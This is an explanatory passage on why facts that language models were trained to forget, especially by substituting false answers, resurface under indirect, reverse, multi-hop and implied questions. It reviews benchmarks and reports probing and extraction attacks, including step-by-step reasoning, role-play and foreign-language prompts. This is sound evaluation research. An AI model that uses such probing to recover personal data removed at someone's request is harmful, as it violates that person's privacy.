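# Why Facts Replaced by Unlearning Resurface in Indirect, Multi-Hop and Implied Questions

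## What is forgetting by substitution, and which questions reach a fact indirectly?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. In a language model, that material is often a fact about a person, and one popular way to remove it is to train the model to give a different answer. A model trained this way can give the new answer when asked directly but the old one when asked indirectly, for instance with a question that leaves out the person's name or asks for something that follows from the fact.

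A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, a procedure runs through an enormous body of text, computes $-\log p$ at each position (where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next), and shifts the parameters slightly to make that quantity smaller. Fine-tuning continues this process on a small, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the answers a developer wants. A model "knows" a novelist's birthplace in the sense that it gives the right city a high probability after the right sort of text, so a developer can't delete that fact like a line in a file.

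People want to remove facts from models for several reasons. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, list personal data that falls under the "right to be forgotten", copyrighted text, and knowledge that helps malicious users. A later survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), adds efficiency and ethics. Retraining from scratch without the offending text would solve the problem, but it takes too much computation to be practical for a single request. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, report that the original training of Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, took over 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while their unlearning step took about one.

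The textbook definition of unlearning uses retraining as the ideal. It splits the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, and the unlearned model should behave like a model trained on $D_r$ alone. In practice, almost nobody has access to all of $D_r$, so a smaller retain set takes its place. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical one, which combines some data close in meaning to the forget set with some general text. The choice of retain set matters because it determines where forgetting has to stop. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a model forget the Challenger disaster but keep the date of the same shuttle's first flight. Similarly, a model made to forget a novelist's birthplace should still know her books, but it is harder to decide whether it should still know her brother's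 birthplace.

### Suppression, refusal and substitution

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, sort the common methods into three families and write down an objective for each. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $x$ for a passage that contains the unwanted knowledge and $q$ for a question about it:

$$\text{suppression:}\quad \min_\theta\ \log p_\theta(x)$$

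$$\text{refusal training:}\quad \min_\theta\ -\log p_\theta(r \mid q)$$

$$\text{substitution:}\quad \min_\theta\ -\log p_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)$$

Suppression reverses ordinary training, making the passage less probable without supplying a replacement. Refusal training teaches a reply $r$, such as "I don't know", while substitution teaches a false or generic answer $\tilde a$ in place of the true one. Formally, refusal training and substitution are the same operation with different target text. The resulting behaviour is quite different, though, because a refusal makes it visible that something is being withheld, unlike an answer such as "Porto".

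Names for unlearning methods vary a lot between papers. Ye and colleagues call substitution "counterfactual tuning". *SoK* (2025) divides methods into those intended to remove knowledge and those intended to suppress it. It classifies gradient ascent, the plainest form of backwards training, as removal, whereas Ye and colleagues classify it as suppression.

Substitution trains a model to give a replacement answer, which lowers the probability of the true one. Suppose the true answer to a question is "Tallinn", the replacement is "Porto", and each is a single token. Before unlearning, the model gives Tallinn a probability of 0.90 and Porto 0.001, so the loss is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. Fine-tuning raises Porto to 0.95, which reduces the loss to about 0.05. Tallinn now has at most 0.05, because the probabilities must add up to one, even though the loss has no term for Tallinn. The loss also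 has no term for any other question, which is one reason to suspect that the change may stay narrow. Most methods add a term for the retain set, $w\cdot(-\log p_\theta(y_r \mid x_r))$, which is ordinary training, weighted by $w$, on questions $x_r$ whose answers $y_r$ should survive.

### Generic labels and invented answers

Eldan and Russinovich turned to substitution because reversing the training loss seemed unworkable for the Harry Potter books. When Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" next mostly damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is". In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" sufficiently unlikely just makes "Hermione" more likely. The researchers instead wanted to know what a model that had never read the books would predict at that point, and to train towards that prediction.

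To approximate it, they had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books and supply a bland counterpart for each, about 1,500 pairs in all. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Ron" became "Tom". The original expressions are the *anchor terms*, the counterparts their *generic translations*. The original model then reads the translated passage and produces a score for every possible next token. A second copy of the model, trained further on the books so that it leans towards Potter at the slightest hint, reads the untranslated passage and does the same. The two sets of scores combine into

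$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $\alpha$ is 5. Any token that the Potter-heavy copy favours gets marked down. The highest-scoring token that remains becomes the label, and fine-tuning teaches the original model to predict that label after the *original* text, names and all. This is the substitution objective with a stretch of the book for $q$ and a generic next token for $\tilde a$. The aim, in their description, is to cut the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" and leave the name itself alone. They reported a handful of leaks themselves.

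*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) uses invented answers and works with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first teach a model about these authors and then make it forget some of them. Because the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can also train a clean reference model that never saw the forgotten ones. For each question and true answer, the method prompts the model to write another version of the answer with plausible but different facts. For example, one TOFU author has a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother. In one invented version, the father is a florist and the mother is a renowned chef. In another, he is a dentist and she is a financial adviser.

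Their loss does more than raise the invented answer. Writing $\pi$ for the model before unlearning, $y_a$ for the invented answer and $y_f$ for the true one, it is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi(y_a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi(y_f\mid x)}\right)$$

plus a retain term. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. One fraction measures how far the invented answer has risen since unlearning began, and the other does the same for the true answer. The loss shrinks when the invented answer rises or the true one falls. So alternate preference optimisation is really substitution with suppression bolted on. Mekala and colleagues also define a stripped-down variant that trains on the invented answers and nothing else, which is the plain substitution objective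 again.

By default, the method trains on five invented answers per question to avoid making the model confident in a single falsehood, which would spread misinformation. But Ye and colleagues point out that independently invented answers contradict each other, as when one training passage has Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Contradictions can also be indirect. If one passage changes his father and another changes his grandfather, the family tree may become impossible even though no two sentences contradict each other.

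Substitution is closely related to knowledge editing, also called fact editing, which updates a model when the world changes. Qiu and colleagues distinguish editing from unlearning by their goals. Editing aims to install a definite new fact, while unlearning aims to remove something without necessarily replacing it. Substitution is a form of unlearning that also installs a definite new answer, so years of editing research on what should happen to neighbouring facts apply to it almost directly.

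### One novelist and her birthplace

Editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In the notation of Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, a change to a fact is $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where $o$ is the old object and $o^*$ the new one. Take an invented novelist, Mara Ilves, and suppose that a model can recall these triples:

- (Mara Ilves, place of birth, Tallinn)
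- (*The Salt Road*, author, Mara Ilves)
- (Mara Ilves's twin brother, place of birth, Tallinn)
- (Tallinn, country, Estonia)
- (Porto, country, Portugal)

Ilves wants her birthplace forgotten, so the first triple is the target fact. The developers choose to replace Tallinn with Porto, which gives (Mara Ilves, place of birth, Tallinn → Porto). They fine-tune on the question "Where was Mara Ilves born?" and a few rewordings of it, and leave the other four triples alone. Someone might then ask the model the following questions.

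| Type of question | Example | Old answer | Answer if the replacement carries through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where was Mara Ilves born? | Tallinn | Porto |
| Reverse | Which novelist was born in Tallinn? | Mara Ilves | Someone else, or nobody |
| Description (a chain with the replaced fact last) | Where was the author of *The Salt Road* born? | Tallinn | Porto |
| Related entity | Where was Mara Ilves's twin brother born? | Tallinn | Unclear |
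| Multi-hop, replaced fact first | In which country was Mara Ilves born? | Estonia | Portugal |
| Implied | Which country's registry holds Mara Ilves's birth record? | Estonia | Portugal |

Some tests only vary how they request the fact. The prompts in *Cascade* (2026), for example, target the same fact in five ways: the original question, a paraphrase, a question about the person that doesn't directly request the fact, a partly filled-in clue, and an outright demand to reconstruct the answer. Most of the other rows in the table cover questions that go through a different fact or reverse the original question.

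A reverse question gives the old answer and asks for the subject. Peleg and colleagues use reverse questions to check whether a model has lost a fact or only avoids it when the topic is named. Birthplaces are hard to test this way because a question like "Which novelist was born in Tallinn?" may have several correct answers. Adding "who wrote *The Salt Road*" makes the answer unique but defeats the purpose, since the book alone identifies the novelist.

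A description question identifies its subject by attributes instead of by name. Peleg and colleagues call these questions "indirect", and one of theirs refers to the Challenger accident only as the disaster of January 1986. *Cascade* instead uses "indirect" for questions about the person that don't ask for the fact.

Many description questions are also multi-hop questions, which need two or more facts joined in a chain. For example, one fact links *The Salt Road* to Mara Ilves, and a second links Ilves to her birthplace. The unnamed link in the middle is the bridge entity, here Ilves. When the replaced fact comes first in the chain, the bridge is the birthplace, as when Mara Ilves is linked to Tallinn and Tallinn to Estonia. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests both positions separately. When the replaced fact comes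 last, the expected answer is still a word from the training, Porto, but the question doesn't name Ilves, and her name is what triggered that answer. When the replaced fact comes first, the question names her, but the training never supplied the expected answer, Portugal. "In which country was the author of *The Salt Road* born?" has both difficulties, since it doesn't name Ilves and the expected answer is Portugal.

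A chain is uninformative if its final answer is the same with or without the replacement. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build questions that ask for the continent of a person's country without naming the country. Such a question would be useless for Ilves, because Tallinn and Porto are both in Europe. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only changes that alter the final answer.

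An implied question asks about a consequence of the fact. In the registry example, the model has to apply a general rule (countries keep records of births on their soil) to one person. Qian and colleagues treat applying a rule to an instance as one of six logical routes to a fact. The others are following a simple chain of facts, recognizing another name for the same thing, finding what meets several conditions at once, eliminating alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a consequence that fails to hold.

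The row for the twin brother is the hard one. His birthplace isn't the target fact, and the developers deliberately left the true answer, "Tallinn", unchanged. But twins nearly always share a birthplace, so a reader can infer hers from his. Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the set of further facts that a change requires a model to add, alter or drop. Whether the brother's birthplace belongs in that set depends on how coherent the invented story has to be, which the training objective for Porto doesn't specify.

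### When an answer counts as a leak

An unlearned model asked for Ilves's country of birth can respond in three ways. It may give the old answer, "Estonia". It may answer "Portugal", which shows propagation, meaning that the replacement has carried through to a fact that depends on it. Or it may give neither answer, for example by saying "Brazil", declining, or producing nonsense. Of these, only "Estonia" is a leak. A mixed reply such as "Porto, in Estonia" is also a leak, because "in Estonia" makes sense only if the old birthplace still influences the model's answer.

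Published scores don't always separate these outcomes. Zhong and colleagues score an edited model on whether it reaches the new answer, so "Estonia" and "Brazil" are equally wrong. They count a chain as solved if any one of three phrasings succeeds. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if none of its queries reveals it, across direct, reverse and indirect questions in fifteen variants each, so "Portugal", "Brazil" and a refusal all pass. A failure rate from an editing paper is therefore not a leak rate, though it is an upper bound on the leak rate when the questions are the same.

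A model can also give the old answer by guessing, without having retained the fact. Ilves is an ordinary Estonian surname, so a model never trained on any text about Mara Ilves might well guess Estonia. Eldan and Russinovich left apparent lucky guesses out of their count for this reason, and Mekala and colleagues note that even a model retrained without the forget set would assign plausible answers a fair amount of probability. A clean comparison therefore requires a model that was never trained on the fact. Researchers can train one for TOFU's fictitious authors, but they usually can't for a real novelist in the training data of a large commercial model.

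## Do replaced facts return when the question leaves out the name?

Eldan and Russinovich tested whether their model had forgotten Harry Potter mostly by giving it the start of a scene and reading what it wrote next. They took 300 prompts from random passages of the books. A completion that revealed a name or detail unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only brought up wizards or fantasy unprompted. The model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When a question named Potter, the model now gave generic answers, such as that he was a British actor, writer and director, and that his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

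Replaced facts did return in two answers in their appendix. Asked for some famous fictional schools, the model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" first and attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, so it kept the name of the school but changed the title of the series. Given the start of a sentence about the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it finished with "Mudblood", as the original model had.

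Eldan and Russinovich describe these leaks as "wikipedia-level knowledge" and speculate that they occur because their training text covered the books but left out the rest of the Potter world, such as the merchandise and the theme park. This doesn't fit their own description of the data very well. The text combined the books (2.1 million tokens) with another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries. Both leaked words occur in the books, and "Hogwarts" is the first entry in the sample they print from their list of replaced terms. The training therefore repeatedly pushed the model away from "Hogwarts", but nearly always after a passage full of other Potter names, which a question about fictional schools doesn't contain. Their explanation may still be partly right, because the training text probably contained few lists of fictional schools, whereas the web pages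 used to train the original model contained many.

"Mudblood" is harder to explain this way, because the prompt mentions the wizarding world, and other prompts with equally strong hints did get generic answers (the Knight Bus became the "Magic Express"). One guess is that GPT-4 left the word off the list of terms to replace, so the translated passages still prompted the model to use it. Another is that the original model was already so sure of the word that extra training on the books barely raised its score. The method only lowers the scores of tokens that this training raises, a weakness Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge.

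### Counting the leaks

*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such leaks happen with four unlearning methods, including a later variant of the Harry Potter method. It sorts its probes into direct, indirect and implied according to the model's responses. A probe is direct if the response confirms the forgotten fact, indirect if the response hints at it through related information, and implied if a reader could infer it. The labels don't show whether a question leaves out the name, and several of the printed probes still contain it, such as "Where does Harry make friends?"

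In their table, the later variant, running on Llama, leaks on 27.5% of direct probes, 40% of indirect ones and 37.5% of implied ones. On the same types of probe, UnStar, a method that trains on invented answers, leaks on 15%, 0% and 17.5% when run on Mistral, another small open model. UnStar is the closest method in the study to plain substitution. Its model gives "Magical Academy" as the school where Harry Potter studies.

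These percentages rest on few questions. The totals Sinha and colleagues report match exactly if each test had 40 direct, 40 implied and 20 indirect probes. In that case, the Harry Potter variant leaked on 11 of 40 direct probes and 8 of 20 indirect ones, which is too few probes to show that indirect ones work better. UnStar's 0% would be 0 out of 20, a score that a method with a true leak rate of one in eight on indirect questions would still get about 7% of the time.

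The paper also contains reporting errors. According to the abstract, 62.5% of the prompts recovered forgotten facts from the Harry Potter variant on Llama, and 50% exposed damage to knowledge the model should have kept. These figures match the direct row for a different method, Opt-Out, which mostly answers with refusals. The text then says the Harry Potter variant did no damage to retained knowledge, but in the table it fails on 62.5% of direct, 57.5% of implied and 15% of indirect questions about retained facts. It's unclear which is correct, so the leak rates for this variant are best treated as rough.

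The scoring adds more noise. Sinha and colleagues searched the responses to direct and indirect probes for keywords such as "Hogwarts" and "Gryffindor", and used a GPT model to judge whether responses to implied probes suggested a connection. Keywords sometimes catch a real leak. When they asked the Harry Potter variant for the name of the school where Potter was sorted, it replied that it had no information on a school called "Hogwarts", which gave away the answer because the question hadn't mentioned Hogwarts. But when they asked who had studied at Hogwarts for seven years, the model replied that it knew of no person by that name, and the keyword there only echoes the question. They also report a 100% failure rate for RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set. The sample response they print is a long string of frogs, foxes and birds, which is a serious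 fault in a product but not a leak.

Opt-Out shows that a refusal can also leak information. When asked which subjects were in Harry's first-year curriculum, the model apologised, said it had no access to that information, and then listed Charms, Transfiguration, Potions and Defense Against the Dark Arts.

### Testing a question form that the training never used

Peleg and colleagues defined their question types by wording, which makes the results easier to interpret. Their protocol, SUITE, covers four real topics with 25 facts each. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. The indirect question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Only direct and reverse questions appear in the training data, so the indirect ones test whether forgetting extends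 to a new form of question. Different AI models write the training and test paraphrases, so a method can't pass by learning one writer's style. As before, a fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question reveals it.

In their most informative experiment, they made Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster in two ways. The first used only direct questions for training, like an earlier benchmark. The second used SUITE's full training data, which adds reverse questions and a more carefully chosen retain set. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed.

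| Method | Type | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any form | Any form, full training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | Suppression | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | Suppression | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | Suppression | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | Scrambled activations | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
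| JensUn++ | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

GradDiff trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set and decrease it on the retain set. NPO and PDU are more elaborate methods of making the true answer less likely without damaging the model. JensUn trains the model to give a short refusal, and JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues introduce, trains it to reply in a full sentence that it can't verify the information.

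RMU looks nearly perfect when tested only with direct questions, which recover one fact out of 25. When indirect questions are included, 20 facts come back. Peleg and colleagues also found that every capitalised "Challenger" triggered RMU's effect, even in questions unrelated to the shuttle, while lower-case "challenger" did not. That fits the idea that the forgetting is tied to the name, which the indirect questions leave out.

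The rise for GradDiff, NPO and PDU is 12 points each, or only three facts. Some of that rise could come from the strict scoring rule, because adding the indirect questions doubles the number of chances for the model to reveal each fact. This effect could not explain RMU's result.

Reverse questions are the bigger problem for two of the suppression methods, NPO and PDU, at 92% each. Adding reverse questions to the training data, along with the better retain set, cut NPO's figure to 0% and PDU's to 24%. The indirect questions, which neither training set contained, still exposed a few extra facts with both methods. It seems that developers can mostly fix the forms of question they think of, and that the fix partly carries over to the rest.

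This creates extra work for substitution, because an invented answer has to fit the question. A developer can reuse a refusal like "I am unable to verify this information" for any form of question. But if the developer changes Mara Ilves's birthplace from Tallinn to Porto, they also have to decide what the model should say when a user asks which novelist was born in Tallinn.

A model can also have a low leak rate because it has lost much more than the target facts. GradDiff, trained on direct questions only, cut accuracy on the retained questions from 51.1% to 23.8%. When Peleg and colleagues had Llama forget all four topics one after another, GradDiff still revealed 38% of the facts in response to at least one question and produced gibberish on 84% of forget-set questions. JensUn leaked 14% of the facts and produced gibberish on 77% of the questions. JensUn++ leaked 3% with no gibberish,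 and retained accuracy fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Some of its training examples begin with the first few words of the true answer and then turn into the refusal, which teaches the model to stop even after it has started to leak. Unfamiliar attacks, such as role-playing and questions in French or Spanish, added at most two points to any method's leak rate.

That is good evidence that questions without the name don't always recover the fact, at least for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and 25 facts per topic. But SUITE compares suppression and refusal methods, none of which trains the model to give an invented answer, so it doesn't measure how often the original fact leaks after substitution.

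### Models that work out the missing name

Leaving out the name makes a question harder even for a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) measures how much harder with a two-trait task, which gives a model one fact about an unnamed "subject" and asks it to choose another fact about the same person from several options. One question describes the Hyperloop, a proposed transport system, and the correct option concerns Neuralink, a brain-implant company. Both are linked to Elon Musk, whom the question doesn't name. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and roughly the same generation, because models had used pronouns and dates as shortcuts in earlier versions.

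On obscure entertainers, GPT-5.4 scored 20.6 points lower without the name than when the question included it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.7 points lower. A low score after unlearning therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's score before unlearning. Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying the person, so accuracy starts at 100%.

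They then used 300 questions and answers about Musk to make two models forget him, using three suppression methods. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the models' written reasoning contained Musk's name and how well the models still answered questions about neighbouring people.

| Model | Method | Two-trait accuracy (%) | Reasoning names Musk (%) | Accuracy on other people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
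| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GradDiff | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | GradDiff | 40.0 | 2.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

Qwen, which writes out its reasoning, named Musk, whom it was supposed to have forgotten, about nine times in ten. Its accuracy on the task was still 58% to 69%. It also lost about a quarter of its accuracy on other people, so the loss specific to Musk is only 5 to 18 points, depending on the method.

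Llama's accuracy on other people collapsed too, as the last column shows, so its apparently much greater forgetting was not confined to Musk. Under NPO, the scores for the two groups of questions were 35.0% and 36.5%, so almost none of the forgetting was specific to him. The questions have at least four options, so guessing would score about 25% or less, and Llama was not far above that on Musk with any of the three methods. Maharjan and Liu call this weight destruction, which seems right.

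They argue that unlearning removed Qwen's direct recall of Musk and left the indirect route intact, but this contrast depends mostly on one method, NPO. NPO cut direct recall, measured as word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, from 0.311 to 0.112. Recall only fell to 0.272 under gradient ascent and 0.282 under GradDiff. Under those two methods, the true answers became far less probable, but what Qwen wrote changed little.

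Maharjan and Liu then used NPO to unlearn other people from technology, sport and entertainment. The reasoning included the person's name in more than 74% of cases for popular people and in none for obscure people, but accuracy for the obscure people stayed between 60% and 90%. They conclude that the model connects the two facts without using the name, and that this is worse for privacy because a filter that looks for names won't catch it. A less worrying explanation is that two facts about the same minor tennis player may resemble each other more than either resembles the wrong options, in which case a model that had never read about the player could match them. Ruling this out would require testing a model trained without the player.

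To check whether Qwen uses the name, the researchers took 50 questions it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Accuracy dropped to 63%. The name clearly helps, but most answers were still correct, and restricting how the model reasons could by itself have caused some of the drop.

The measure of named reasoning counts any appearance of the name, even when the model considers Musk and rejects him. Naming the person is also a leak only if the developers wanted the model to forget everything about that person, as they did here. If they wanted it to forget only Mara Ilves's birthplace, reasoning that identifies her as the author of *The Salt Road* wouldn't be a leak.

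Not all of this carries over to substitution, because all three methods only suppress facts. A substituted model should still be able to recover a missing name from a description, but what happens next might be different. Once the model writes "Mara Ilves was born in" in its reasoning, it is close to the text that training tied to Porto. A substituted model that reasons in writing could therefore answer "Porto" to a question that never names her, whereas a model that answers immediately says "Tallinn". A suppressed model has no replacement answer to give. ShadowBench can't settle this, so the effect of written reasoning on replaced facts needs its own experiments.

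### Checking the answer instead of the question

If a question can always be reworded, a developer might do better to check the model's answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without changing the model's parameters. The model first drafts an answer. A search engine that matches words then uses the question and the draft together to find the most similar entries in a list of forbidden facts. A small add-on to the model, the corrector, checks whether the draft leaks any of those entries and rewrites it only if it does.

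The test used the 400 questions in the largest forget set of TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. GPT-4o rewrote each question in five ways that left out the author's name. For example, a question about the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa became one about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". GPT-4o then judged, using a second prompt, whether the answers leaked the original facts.

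| Method | Leaks, direct questions (%) | Leaks, indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| Model never trained on the forgotten authors | 23.75 | 3.60 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 2.05 |
| Refusal training | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| NPO | 8.50 | 3.15 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |
| Instruction in the prompt to know nothing | 58.50 | 22.35 |
| ECO (detects and garbles sensitive questions) | 12.75 | 13.85 |
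| Answer correction | 2.25 | 4.80 |

Even the original model, which still has all the facts, reveals the fact on only 15.6% of the indirect questions. Many of these questions are too vague to identify one author. The 69.2% reduction that Kim and colleagues report for their method is therefore a drop from 15.6% to 4.8%. The second row is the more useful comparison, because a model that never saw these authors still "leaks" 3.6% of the time by guessing. The original model leaks 12 percentage points more than that, answer correction 1.2, ECO about 10 and RMU about 11. RMU again blocks answers to direct questions but barely reduces leaks on indirect ones, this time with a different model and different facts.

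GradDiff, refusal training and NPO do slightly better than answer correction on indirect questions. But their scores for matching the correct answers about the retained authors drop from 0.995 to about 0.5, while answer correction's score doesn't drop. The refusal method here is much cruder than JensUn++, which may be why it does so much worse than refusal did in SUITE. Telling the model in its prompt to know nothing about the authors made indirect leaks more common than doing nothing. If that instruction names the author, it supplies the name that the question left out.

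On direct questions, answer correction goes well below the floor of 23.75%, which is high because some facts are easy to guess. For example, when asked how Baku had inspired one author, a model that had not been trained on facts about him wrote about the city's rich history and diverse culture, which was close to the true answer. Kim and colleagues prioritized preventing leaks over resembling a retrained model, so their corrector also steers away from correct guesses.

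The corrected answers are also inconsistent. In the example that introduces the method, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is actually a civil engineer, but the corrected answer makes him a renowned artist when the question names her and a chef when it doesn't. The corrector rewrites each answer separately, so there is no single replacement fact that related answers can agree with. Anyone who asks both questions can tell that something is wrong, even though neither answer reveals his real profession.

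The method may succeed partly because its training data included direct and indirect questions about other TOFU authors. It also protects a model only when every answer has to pass through the corrector, so someone with a copy of the original parameters can bypass it. A more important limit for implied questions is that the retrieval step can miss the relevant entry. Suppose the forbidden list includes the entry "Mara Ilves was born in Tallinn", and a user asks which country's registry holds the birth record of the author of *The Salt Road*. The draft answer, "Estonia", shares no distinctive word with that entry, so the search may never retrieve it. Even if it does, the corrector is instructed to pass any answer that the entries don't explicitly support.

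## Do multi-hop questions and step-by-step reasoning recover a replaced fact?

Estonia, the old answer to the chained question about Mara Ilves's country of birth, appears nowhere in the forget set. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how often chains like this survive unlearning, and they describe their study as the first to do so.

Choi and colleagues took their questions from MQuAKE, the dataset that Zhong and colleagues built to test fact editing. Each MQuAKE item contains a chain of facts, a changed version of at least one of them, a question about each fact, and a question that needs the whole chain. Choi and colleagues kept only the original facts, so their test has no replacement answers. The full forget set has 1,046 single facts, and 1,036 chained questions pass through at least one of them. The chains average 2.3 hops, and most contain only one forgotten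 fact. Any fact that appeared in more than two chains went into the retain set, so the forget set leaves out the facts shared by the most chains.

Choi and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress the true answer. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" over the true answer, so it combines refusal training with suppression. All three wrecked the model within one pass through the data unless the researchers also trained on a retain set. The table shows probing accuracy, in per cent, with that extra training, when the methods targeted 523 facts, half of the full forget set.

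| Method | Forgotten single facts | Chains through a forgotten fact | Retained single facts | Retained chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.8 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| DPO | 65.4 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| NPO | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |

About two thirds of the forgotten facts still passed the direct test, so the model should still answer some of the chains that depend on them. But if it answered a chain correctly exactly when it still passed the test on the forgotten fact, accuracy on these chains would have dropped to about 65%, and under DPO it stayed at 90.3%. Accuracy on retained chains fell to 95.4%, so only about 5 points of the loss were specific to the forgotten chains, compared with 29 points for single facts. Larger forget sets lowered accuracy on the forgotten chains further, but accuracy on retained chains fell too,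 and Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to general damage.

Probing accuracy is a weak measure of leaks. It counts a fact as remembered if the true answer ranks first among the model's predictions, whether or not the model would write that answer for a user. Choi and colleagues also scored the written answers with ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer reappears, in order, in the model's reply. Before any unlearning, Llama scored 98.1% on the chains by probing accuracy but only 29.2 out of 100 by ROUGE-L. Some of that gap comes from ROUGE-L itself, which, as Qian and colleagues point out, gives no credit for "soccer" when the reference answer is "association football".

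The two measures diverge most on Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller model. After DPO, its probing accuracy on the forgotten chains, which is based on ranking, rose from 81.4% to 91.1%, while the ROUGE-L score of its written answers fell from 52.6 to 6.7. Those answers revealed almost nothing, but the model had also nearly stopped answering retained chains correctly (53.8 to 9.8). Written answers matter more here because a leak is something a user can read, and Llama's score on them fell only from 29.2 to 24.0 under DPO.

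A model can also answer a multi-hop question correctly by guessing. One question asks which continent a French rugby team's country is on. The original Llama model wrongly placed the team in the United Kingdom but still gave the right answer, "Europe". Because there are so few continents to choose from, a model can get such a question right even after losing the fact in the middle.

### Splitting the question and checking each part

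Choi and colleagues propose a remedy, MUNCH, which relies on unlearning working better on single facts. For a question like "In which country was the author of *The Salt Road* born?", it would work as follows.

1. GPT-4o splits the question into parts, using phrases such as "that person" so that no part has to wait for an earlier answer: who wrote *The Salt Road*, where was that person born, and which country is that place in?
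2. The *original* model, from before unlearning, answers each part in turn.
3. The unlearned model reads those answers and computes $-\log p$ for each one, which is high when the answer looks unlikely to it.
4. If any part scores above a threshold, the system declines to answer. Otherwise it returns the answer to the last part.

This cut probing accuracy on Llama's forgotten chains from about 90% to about 7% with all three unlearning methods. It also lowered accuracy on retained chains by 9 to 15 points, because the unlearned model gives some harmless answers a low probability too. Choi and colleagues chose the threshold by plotting the scores of the forget set against those of held-out retained questions. The test questions come from the same forget set, so results on new requests could be worse.

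MUNCH adds a check at answer time and removes nothing from the model. The developer must keep the original model running, since it writes the provisional answers. In practice the system also keeps the forgotten facts in a searchable store, so that it can skip the calculation when part of a question closely matches one of them. A company that used MUNCH after someone asked it to delete her birthplace would therefore hold the birthplace in both the original model and the store. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the parameters and that a determined attacker could still extract it. They doubt that training could remove every chain safely, since nearly all knowledge may be connected through enough hops.

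The MUNCH paper doesn't include a test on a model with a replacement answer, but the check should work there too. A model trained to say "Porto" gives "Tallinn" a very low probability, so step 3 would flag it. But the system would then refuse to answer, which defeats the purpose of an invented answer.

### Adding hops one at a time

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, made models forget whole people, such as Stephen King, and wrote the test questions from what each model itself knew beforehand. They started by asking the model about King and turned its answers into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then asked about each new entity, and repeated the process up to three steps out. To stop this network from exploding, each step added only 80% as many entities as the one before, which left about 140 per person at depth three. The model also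 rated how relevant each triple was to King, and it merged different names for the same thing. Finally, a path through the network became a question that ends at the forgotten person:

- **One hop:** Who wrote *The Shining*?
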